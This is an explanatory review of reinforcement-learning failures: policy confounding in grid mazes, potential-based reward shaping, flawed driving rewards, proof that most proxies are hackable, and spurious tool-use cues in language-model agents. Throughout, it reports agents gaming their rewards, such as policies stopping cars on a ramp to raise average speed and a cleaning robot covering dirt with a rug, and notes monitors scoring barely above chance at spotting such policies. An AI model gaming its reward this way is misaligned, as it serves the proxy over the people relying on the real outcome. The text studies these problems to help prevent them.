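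DQN did much better, performing optimally in both versions of each task long after it had converged. Its replay memory held 100,000 steps, which still included exploration by earlier policies. When the researchers cut the memory to the last 10,000 steps, the T-Maze agents performed worse on the ice, since nearly all the remaining data came from recent and very similar policies. DQN could cope even with the small memory if it kept taking 10% random actions, instead of reducing exploration to zero as in the original set-up.

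For PPO, the researchers replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one 20% of the time. This prevented the decline in the T-Maze and helped in Diversion, but it was not enough in Key2Door, probably because random steps rarely take an agent the whole length of the corridor without the key. In a later version of the task with two actions, 20% random moves would mean taking the best action about 90% of the time. Under such a policy, the agent lacks the key on fewer than one in a thousand visits to the cell beside the door.

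Adding more noise is not always an option. It can change which policy is best. For example, a path along the edge of a cliff is a good choice only for an agent that does not take random steps. In safety-critical work, the agent may not be allowed to try random actions.

### How the advantage function can help

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that many policy-gradient algorithms already contain a partial remedy: the advantage, which is the actual return minus the expected one. These algorithms normally use it to make their updates less noisy, but Suau shows that it also reduces the weight of whatever the policy does most often.

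Suppose the network has come to ignore the key. Its estimate V of the expected return in the cell beside the door is then an average over visits with the key and visits without it. Take one particular case, such as having the key and moving right. Let P be the share of visits on which this case occurs, Q its return, and Q̃ the average return of all the other cases. Then V = P · Q + (1 − P) · Q̃, so the advantage is

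A = Q − V = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃).

The factor 1 − P makes the updates for common cases small and leaves those for rare cases near full size.

Suau works this out for a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Opening the door with the key earns 1, reaching it without the key earns 0, and each step costs 0.01. The table gives the figures for moving right from the cell beside the door, when the representation consists of location alone:

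| How often the policy takes the best action | Visits with the key | Q with the key | Q without the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If the algorithm multiplies its updates by Q, every visit with the key pushes the policy towards moving right equally hard, however established the habit is. The rare visit without the key has no effect because its Q is 0. If the algorithm uses the advantage instead, a visit with the key hardly changes the policy any more in the bottom row, and a visit without it pushes against moving right more than 150 times as hard.

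With unlimited data, it would not matter whether the policy was trained on Q or on the advantage, Q − V, because subtracting V leaves the average update unchanged. But a batch in these experiments held only 32 steps, and may easily contain no visit to the cell without the key. Training on Q then keeps making "move right" more probable there, and the few visits that could correct the habit become even rarer.

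PPO failed in the 2023 experiments even though it normally uses advantages. Suau attributes this to most implementations of PPO normalizing the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If all the advantages in a batch are tiny, dividing by an equally tiny standard deviation restores them to ordinary size, and the benefit is lost.

The experiments support this. Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, on the same three grid worlds with 10 seeds. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and modified versions, while agents trained on Q did poorly in the modified ones. Normalizing the advantages made PPO fail the Key2Door test again. Larger batches, which are more likely to include the rare cases, helped agents trained on Q in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in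 the T-Maze. Changing only the key, signal or row in the network's input showed that agents trained on advantages still used that information, while those trained on Q largely ignored it where their habits had made it redundant.

It is less clear which part of the mechanism produces the benefit. In the T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages also kept using a variety of routes, while those trained on Q settled on one route for each signal. This continued variety may matter more than the extra weight on rare cases.

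The proof also assumes that Q reflects the full state, which is reasonable when Q comes at least partly from returns the agent received. The formula no longer holds if the network that estimates Q also ignores the key. No weighting can help with a case that never appears in the data. Suau does not claim that the advantage guarantees a causal representation, and draws no conclusion about tasks more complex than these.

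### Evidence from larger environments

Suau and colleagues designed their grid worlds to expose the problem, and they leave open how common it is in realistic settings. The closest evidence comes from simulated robots. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) let one trained agent control a robot, then handed control to a separately trained agent mid-run. They took the handover points from high-scoring runs, so a competent agent should have been able to continue.

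PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests but in 81.6% of tests where they took over from other PPO agents. The researchers noticed a similar pattern in agents trained with another algorithm, SAC, each of which kept its balance by holding its upper body in a particular posture that differed from agent to agent. An agent that takes over has to correct the previous agent's posture without falling. For a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over, the average failure rate after a handover was at most 10% for any pair of algorithms.

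Suau and colleagues count this as a simple form of policy confounding, but it is weaker evidence than the maze experiment because nobody tested which observations the humanoid agents had learned to ignore. The agents may just never have learned to recover from an unfamiliar posture. DQN's good performance also does not carry over to every algorithm that learns from a replay memory, because old experience helps only if it includes the right kind of detour. SAC and TD3 use a replay memory too, but they failed after 38.0% and 60.5% of humanoid handovers from agents trained with the same algorithm.

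Researchers have found related problems in other systems. He (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that MuZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, learns a model that generalizes poorly to unseen policies. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe language-model agents whose written reasoning stops depending on the input during training, although they trace this to rewards that vary too little between attempts.

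The most promising remedies start the agent in more varied states. Lan and colleagues began some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier, favouring those where its current estimate of the return was low. This reduced SAC's failure rate after humanoid handovers from 38.0% to 5.8% without reducing ordinary performance.

Exploring more is not enough to prevent false correlations, according to *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024). In the simplest example, an agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and must reach the centre. Each starting point has its own background colour, so on the direct routes the colour perfectly predicts the right move. PPO agents learned all four cases but failed when the background was a new colour. Visiting every end of the cross with every background colour breaks this correlation.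 But value-based methods estimate the return from one state partly from their estimate for the next, and these estimates are often wrong for states the agent rarely visits. Training on the wrong estimates can teach the network new false correlations.

The Explore-Go method starts each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, which the main agent does not learn from. The agent then attempts the task from where those steps end and learns from that attempt, so it gets both varied starting points and accurate estimates of return. In a grid of four rooms, DQN agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar layouts than DQN agents that just explored more, even though the ones that explored more had tried a larger share of the possible moves. The method also improved results in a first-person maze and in simulated control tasks.

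## Hand-written rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

In the Frozen T-Maze the reward was correct, and the agent failed because its own behaviour kept the informative cases out of its data. More varied data won't fix the problem when the reward function itself is wrong, because the policy is already doing what the function rewards. Engineers write many reward functions by hand, often as a short weighted sum that anyone can check before training starts, yet people have still missed some very large faults.

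### Points for the wrong thing

In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey. She also earns points by punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight because punching brings a higher total reward than climbing. Their decision-tree agents reached about 91% of the human score this way without completing the level.

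To fix this, the researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey. The route zigzags upwards, so the code rewards each pixel moved to the left on some floors and to the right on the others, penalises movement the wrong way by the same amount, and adds a smaller reward for climbing. Agents trained with this extra reward completed the level.

Their scores, however, suggest that Kangaroo may have an exploration problem instead of, or as well as, a faulty reward. The agents that rescued the joey averaged 4,050 of the game's own points, against 2,777 for the decision-tree agents without the extra reward, whose scores varied by more than 1,300 between runs. If the rescue earns that many points, punching was not the best policy even under the original reward, and the agents may have settled on it because it is easier to discover. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and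 Steinhardt (2022) mention earlier Kangaroo agents that kept repeating a loop for a small reward, which they also call suboptimal. The same ambiguity arose in the 5 × 5 grid, where an agent kept entering a pit worth +5 although the goal was worth more.

### Bonuses for getting closer

Adding rewards to guide learning, as in Kangaroo, is called reward shaping. Designers are tempted to use it when the real reward comes late, because an agent that starts with random moves may never reach that reward. But a shaping reward can change which policy is best.

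Suppose an agent receives a bonus of 1 for each step towards a goal and pays nothing for a step away from it. It can step forward, step back and repeat, which earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The return is

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²),

or about 50 at γ = 0.99. If the goal is ten steps away and worth 10, walking straight there earns about 9.6 in bonuses and 9.1 for the goal after discounting, 18.7 in total. Even when the agent is one step from the goal, finishing pays better than pacing back and forth only if the goal is worth almost 49.

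In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the case to a few states in a row. Every step gives a reward of -1, a step in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. A step forward and a step back together gain 1, so without discounting the agent can exceed any goal reward by repeating the two steps indefinitely.

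The solution is to charge for moving away exactly what the agent earned by moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, do this with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, add up the shaping rewards over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each one as usual:

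[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the run goes on indefinitely and γ is below 1, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the run started and not on what the agent did. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

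The same result follows from the equation that the best possible action values Q* satisfy:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)].

Klassen's slides subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the equation for the task with shaping, and its solution is the original Q* minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it doesn't change which action has the highest value.

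Let Φ be minus the agent's distance to the goal, which starts at ten steps. Walking to the goal now earns a discounted total of exactly 10 in shaping rewards. Pacing back and forth forever also earns 10, as does standing still forever, at 0.1 per step. The returns of the three behaviours therefore differ only by the reward for reaching the goal.

When an episode ends after a finite number of steps T, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish. If Φ measures a car's progress and a crash ends the episode, a car that crashes near its destination keeps most of its progress reward. Setting Φ to zero in every end state prevents this.

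Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all of it by a positive constant, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer can assume more about the task.

The theorem has two limits in practice. Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is optimal, even when that policy is bad, so it cannot repair a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. It also does not guarantee fast learning, which depends on how good Φ is. Klassen notes that the ideal Φ would be the true value of each state, and suggests approximating it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with such shaping makes the same updates as one without it that starts with Φ as its initial estimate of the Q-values. Experience can therefore correct a poor choice of Φ, though this may take a long time.

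### The case for shaping anyway

Avoiding shaping altogether is often unrealistic. In the Atari game Skiing, the player loses points for time at every step but receives the points for passing between pairs of flags only at the end of the run. This delay makes it very hard for an agent to connect those points with the flags it passed much earlier. Without shaping, Delfosse and colleagues' agents averaged −23,004, which is worse than both random play (−17,098) and a human player (−4,336).

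The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between the flags. They then added a reward for speed, and the agents averaged −6,530. The shaping worked only because somebody watched the agent, saw what was wrong and changed the reward again. Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, a study of walking robots, that a well-designed shaping reward can make learning much faster, while a naive one can conflict with the desired behaviour.

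Designers can keep most of the benefit by writing the real reward and the shaping reward as separate terms and reporting the return from each. They would then see during training if the shaped return rose while the real return stayed flat. According to a review of rewards for self-driving cars, few designers do this.

### The crash rate at which driving stops paying

A driving reward has to combine several goals, such as progress and safety, so the designer has to choose weights. Suppose a car earns 1 for every kilometre and loses 100 for every crash. If it crashes c times per kilometre, its expected reward per kilometre is 1 − 100c, which is zero at c = 0.01. A policy that crashes once every 100 km therefore earns the same as a parked car, even though the penalty looks severe, and one that crashes less often earns more. This calculation leaves out the reward a car loses when a crash ends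 its drive early, which makes the effective penalty for a crash in the middle of a trip somewhat larger.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did such sums for published rewards. They reviewed 19 papers and examined 10 of them in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. They compare three drives: one that succeeds, one that goes well until a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. The break-even point is the success probability p at which

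G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the return. At that point the car drives (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) trip lengths per crash, with the 0.5 standing for the half-finished trip. For the simple reward above and trips of 10 km, G is 0 for parking, 10 for success and 5 − 100 = −95 for the crash. This makes p about 0.905, and the formula again gives 100 km per crash.

One of the real rewards, for crossing a junction, gave +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. With these returns, a car that crossed successfully with probability p = 0.835, crashing about one time in six, would score as well on average as a car that never moved. Over crossings of about 20 metres, that is one crash every 110 metres.

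Seven of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison had no break-even point, because they ranked the crash above staying parked. For example, the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the papers use, gives 1 point for every metre of progress. On a 1 km trip, a crash halfway scores 501 and staying parked scores 0. The penalty for total collision damage is 0.00002, equal to the reward for driving 0.02 mm.

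The most cautious of the nine rewards broke even at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues compared this with a rough estimate for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States, who crash about 2,000 times less often. Matching even that standard would require raising the crash penalty in the simple reward at the start from 100 to about 2,000.

These estimates depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, and Knox and colleagues ignore discounting. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. But the gaps are so large that different assumptions would hardly change the conclusion.

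Comparing the crash with parking is one of eight sanity checks the review proposes. A reward that fails any of the first four has a problem, and failing any of the others is a warning.

| What to look for | What the review found, or its example |
|---|---|
| Shaping that may change the best policy | 13 of 19 papers shaped their rewards, and 2 more arguably did |
| A ranking that contradicts an obvious human preference | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash halfway above staying parked |
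| Too much tolerance of risk | None of 9 rewards demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| A loophole that a policy can learn | A racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
| A missing outcome | Passenger comfort is left out, so jerky driving costs nothing |
| An outcome counted twice | A collision penalty overlaps with a penalty for repair costs |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process had done this |
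| An incomplete description | 9 of 10 papers left out details such as the discount factor |

The shaping terms rewarded rules of thumb for good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or not changing lanes, each of which can be the wrong thing to do. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight shaped rewards that the review examined closely came with a separate statement of the true reward or any guarantee that the shaping was safe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) still lists a desired speed among the usual components of rewards for car following and lane keeping.

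Low crash penalties have a reasonable defence. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may correctly learn that it should not drive, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues answer that this is a training problem and should not determine the definition of good driving. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The second option is a form of shaping, but a temporary one, so the policy finishes training on the right reward. They leave it to later work to show that agents can learn to drive under a reward that passes the checks.

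Weights are difficult to choose partly because the quantities have different units. The review suggests converting everything into money, and some of these conversions already exist. For example, in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. Even with a common unit, a term that looks simple can be wrong. If progress counts in proportion to the distance covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest.

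Designing a reward by trial and error is the most worrying entry in the table for anyone who relies on a finished reward function. The designer trains an agent, observes its behaviour, adjusts the reward's weights and repeats until the behaviour looks right. This removes only the loopholes that one algorithm finds in a given amount of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then usually train the final agent for longer, which gives it a chance to find others.

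### Almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues studied mathematically whether a more careful designer could write a simplified reward with no loopholes. They call a simplified reward, or proxy, hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's preference between two sets of rooms. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two. Omitting rooms is harmless here as long as they are together worth no more than any single room the proxy includes. Ignoring differences in importance can be similarly harmless. A proxy that gives 1 per room is safe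 if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the proxy ranks cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

These cases are safe only because the robot's choices are deterministic. If it can act at random, the proxy that omits the kitchen becomes hackable too. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, gets an average proxy reward of 0.1 a day, while one that cleans the kitchen every day gets 0, even though its work is worth ten times as much to the owner.

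The paper's first theorem generalizes this. If a set of policies includes all the ways of randomizing between actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's value J is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. If each policy is a point with those frequencies as its coordinates, a reward function defines a plane over the points whose height is J. When two planes tilt in different directions, some small step raises J on one and lowers it on the other. Randomized policies fill a solid region, so that step leads to another possible policy.

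Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, does not help, because both sets still contain such a region. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. The theorem applies both to hand-written rewards and to rewards learned from human judgements.

The theorem rules out a proof of safety based on the proxy alone. A designer who wants assurance has to limit how hard the training optimizes, limit the available policies, or test the trained policy before using it. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the harmful policies, which is a question for experiments. One misranked pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would ever produce those policies. The definition also treats ranking a policy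 too low the same as ranking it too high. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would rank such a robot too low.

### Early experiments with more capable policies

Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments of this kind in 2022. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in highway traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They also defined the true rewards, trained policies on the faulty ones, and measured how those policies scored on the true ones.

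They sorted the faults into three types. In misweighting, the proxy reward gives the right things the wrong relative importance. In an ontological fault, it captures the right idea with a different quantity, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. In a fault of scope, it measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as traffic speed near only one junction.

The main experiment varied the size of the policy network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. This happened with only one of the four misweighted rewards, but with three of the four ontological faults and the single fault of scope. Nine cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the results fit the idea that misweighting does less harm because the reward still includes the right quantity.

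In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. The clearest example is a highway where cars join from a ramp and the proxy reward is average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose while the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Testing only the smaller networks would not have revealed this.

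Pan and colleagues also tried other measures of capability. More precise control of the cars lowered the true reward but barely changed the proxy reward. More testing for infections, which gave the epidemic policy better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, with a proxy that underweighted smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The count of five excludes Riverraid because network size alone did not produce the effect.

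Whether some of these results count as failures depends on what one accepts as the true reward. In the epidemic, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward also includes a penalty for the political damage of imposing rules before people can see the danger. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which counted against them because the true reward was the patient's expected costs. Many patients would prefer the larger network. The stopped cars are much better evidence of failure, because no driver wants to wait on a ramp indefinitely.

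A high correlation between proxy and true reward did not prevent reward hacking. The correlation was positive in most cases, including several where reward hacking occurred, and was usually somewhat lower at the end of training than near the beginning. Correlation describes behaviour a policy has already shown, and further optimization can lead to behaviour where the two rewards diverge.

The researchers also tested whether monitors could detect the bad policies without access to the true reward. Each monitor compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked and found acceptable. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. All three reported monitors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, although one reached 88% on the epidemic task. Knowing that a policy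 behaves differently from a trusted one is not enough to tell whether it is worse.

The networks were tiny by today's standards (one of the trusted policies had a single hidden layer of four units), so the sizes at which behaviour changed are only of historical interest. But the ramp example shows why a reward tuned by trial and error on one agent may fail with a better one.

### Dirt under the rug

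*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a remedy in a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. A robot can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy is a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. The sensor barely distinguished between two hand-coded policies tested on 20 layouts. A policy that covered all the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and made no deliveries, while one that took dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and made 3.6 deliveries on average.

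Osei then trained a DQN agent on the sensor's signal, with potential-based shaping to help it find the dirt. As the theorem implies, the shaping did not correct the faulty reward. The agent finished with a sensor score of 23, two covered cells and no deliveries.

The remedy adds a cost of 1 whenever the robot covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still holding dirt when the episode ends. Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has either reached the bin or fallen under one of these two charges, so over an episode

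proxy gain = true reward + cost.

Osei subtracted twice the cost from the training reward. The new agent also scored 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and made two of the four possible deliveries.

Osei emphasizes that the agent never received the true reward in training. But the proxy gain minus twice the cost equals the true reward minus the cost, so leaving the shaping aside, the designer had supplied the true reward in another form. This makes the result less impressive, though the approach is still useful where covering is easier to detect than delivery. It also requires knowing in advance how the robot might cheat.

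The penalty was not enough by itself, either. Training also relied on 20 recorded episodes of real cleaning, which made up half of each batch. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote these recordings, and the agent went back towards making no deliveries. Covering takes one action but a delivery takes a whole sequence, so removing the incentive to cover does not teach the agent how to deliver.

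The evidence comes from a single layout, and the reported figures do not all agree. The sensor starts at 20, so the first agent's final score of 23 means that three units disappeared, but the identity check gives two. For the second agent, Osei reports that no dirt was picked up and abandoned. Its cost was 1 although it covered nothing, so it was holding a unit at the end.

A stricter version would cap the number of cheats instead of subtracting a penalty for them. If the episode stops after K acts of covering or abandoning dirt, the true reward can be at most K below the proxy gain, in any episode and for any policy. Osei derived this guarantee but did not train an agent under it. The guarantee holds only if the list of cheats is complete. If the robot could also block the sensor, the proxy would rise without adding to the count, and the cap would never take effect.

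## Rewards that judge only the final result

Adding reward terms for good behaviour along the way can backfire, as it did in the driving rewards. A simpler option is to reward only the final result. Developers commonly train language models this way on questions with known answers. The model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however it got there. *BIRD-RL* (2026), which trains language models to repair database queries, reports that extra proxy rewards led to reward hacking, so its last training stage rewards only a solution that works.

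An outcome-only reward has fewer terms to exploit, but it doesn't evaluate the choices a policy makes before reaching the outcome. Those choices matter most for language-model agents, which can call tools such as a web search or a Python interpreter before they answer.

### Why a useless habit can survive

Suppose an agent picks one tool T to help with a question x. *Spurious Tool Use* writes its expected reward as

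P(R = 1 | x) = Σ π(T | x) · P(R = 1 | x, T),

where π(T | x) is the chance that the policy picks tool T, P(R = 1 | x, T) is how often that choice leads to a right answer, and the sum runs over all the tools. Using no tool can count as one of the options. Say the agent gets a certain maths question right 75% of the time whether or not it searches the web first. If it searches with probability p, its expected reward is 0.75p + 0.75(1 − p), which is 0.75 for every p. Always searching scores the same as never searching.

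The same thing happens in the training updates. The study used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each question. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight attempts use a search and four don't, and three of each four are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.577 and each wrong one −1.732. The advantages add up to zero both for the four attempts that search and for the four that don't, so on balance training pushes the agent neither towards searching nor away from it.

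*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) proves a more general version for a simplified language model. The ratio ρ is the chance of final success if the model takes a given step, divided by the chance if it doesn't. The expected update to the model's preference for that step is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ, so it is zero when taking the step doesn't change the chance of success (ρ = 1).

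An outcome-only reward can teach good steps when those steps raise the chance of success. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded only for their final verdict on a solution also got better at locating its first error, though the gains were smaller in agent tasks than in mathematics. But whether a step helps depends on what the model does next. In an example from Barzilai and colleagues, a model chooses A or B twice. Two As always succeed, two Bs succeed half the time, and a mixture always fails. If the model picks A with probability p each time, starting with A succeeds with probability p, and starting with B succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. A is therefore the better start only if p is above 1/3. A model that begins below this value learns to choose B both times and remains at 50% success.

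Current models have habits that make no difference to the result. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave five models a choice between two order-placing tools that differed only in name. All five picked the tool listed first in 92–100% of trials. When the task was to send an email with a copy to another person, and only one tool had a field for the copy, all five chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. The experiment does not show where the preference for the first tool came from, but an outcome-only reward would not discourage this kind of preference.

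### Cues that trigger a web search

*Spurious Tool Use* tested whether training could link a model's use of a tool to a cue that has no bearing on whether a question requires the tool. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematical questions from the DeepMath collection, for which Python helps. In each run, the researchers added one cue to all the questions of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. The cue for factual questions was a line naming a web index as their source, a "reference" tag, or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. The cue for mathematical questions was a notebook-cell header, the opening line of a Python script, or a "code" tag.

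After training, the researchers gave the agent the same test questions with and without the cue and subtracted one tool-call rate from the other. This is an intervention test because only the cue changes. The table shows how often agents trained with cues on the factual questions searched the web when given mathematical questions. GSM8K is a set of school word problems that the agents had not trained on.

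| Cue | Test | Searches, with / without cue | Accuracy, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% / 2.7% | 53.4% / 54.0% |
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% / 0.9% | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% / 1.8% | 56.4% / 57.8% |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% / 1.2% | 86.4% / 89.2% |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% / 1.7% | 48.8% / 57.4% |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5% / 0.0% | 81.6% / 93.4% |

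An agent trained on the same questions without the web-index line searched in only 1.5% of GSM8K cases when the line appeared, so the line does not prompt searches by itself.

Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this shortcut. On GSM8K, the web-index line raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions. The difference would then be about seven questions, which could easily be chance. The agent can search, ignore what it finds and still do the sum correctly. The ordinary GSM8K test wouldn't reveal the searches either, because its questions do not contain the cue.

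The answer tags are an exception, because accuracy on GSM8K fell by 11.8 points when they were present. The agent searched in 9.5% of cases, so needless searching could explain at most 9.5 points of that drop, even if every search had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Even when they don't reduce accuracy, needless searches take time, cost money, and expose the agent to bad information. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with deliberately corrupted tool results. The models adopted the false content from web searches in 68.0% of cases, and corrupted results often replaced answers that the models got right without tools.

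### When the shortcut forms

In the study, the shortcut formed only when the agent had mastered the tool, the cue's meaning fitted the tool, and the correlation in training was strong enough.

The evidence for mastery is a difference between the two halves of the training set. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on held-back factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematical ones stayed between 45% and 50%. Only the search cues produced shortcuts. This could also be because the code cues were too weak to suggest Python, so the researchers put the code cues on factual questions and the search cues on mathematical ones. Each cell of the table gives the change in needless calls caused by the cue, across three cues and two tests.

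| Questions with the cue in training | Cue fits the tool | Cue fits the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (search, mastered) | +7.7 to +39.2 points | 0.0 to +3.5 points |
| Mathematical (Python, not mastered) | −0.3 to +5.2 points | −1.2 to +2.2 points |

The top row is good evidence that the cue's meaning matters, because the effect nearly disappears when the cue suggests Python instead of search, even though both cells use the same training questions, tool and tests.

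The evidence that mastery matters is weaker. The two cells on the left differ in tool, question type and cues as well as in mastery, and search is the only tool the agent mastered. The bottom right cell doesn't isolate the effect of mastery either, because the agent had not mastered the tool and the cue did not fit it. A better experiment would train an agent until it had also mastered Python, or test the search agent at several points during training.

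Mastery may also be a proxy for how much the tool improves results during training. If Python hardly changed the agent's chance of solving the mathematical questions, ρ was close to 1 and little reinforcement could become linked to any cue. In that case, an agent that had mastered a tool before training might be fairly safe, whereas the researchers' explanation implies that it would be vulnerable.

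Other work supports the idea that meaning affects which tool a model chooses. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested seven models on sets of interchangeable tools and found that the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request. Li, Qiao and Gao found that renaming an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of choices to 1–10%, while renaming it "receiver" left the share at 35–51%. The name "recipient_id" suggests an account number instead of an email address.

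To measure the effect of correlation, the researchers varied what percentage of the training questions with answer tags were factual. The tags raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points at 100%, by 11.7 at 80%, and not at all at 70%. The researchers put the threshold at roughly 80%, but they tested only one cue, with one run at each percentage. In the mazes with cheese, breaking the correlation in at most about 10% of levels was enough to prevent the wrong habit, but here breaking it in 20% of the tagged questions was not. A plausible reason is that a mouse in the wrong corner loses its reward, while an agent that searches needlessly usually keeps it.

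All these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 training questions and a single random seed per run. The increase in searches is probably not due to chance, since it appeared with all three search cues on both tests, but its size could differ a lot in another run. The researchers inserted the cues by hand, so the study does not show how often ordinary training data contain such strong correlations. These could easily arise, for example if a developer combines datasets that use different prompt templates.

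### Charging for unnecessary calls

The simplest remedy is a fixed charge for every tool call. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, work out when a call is worth making under such a charge:

P(right with tool) − P(right without tool) > λ · ΔC / R,

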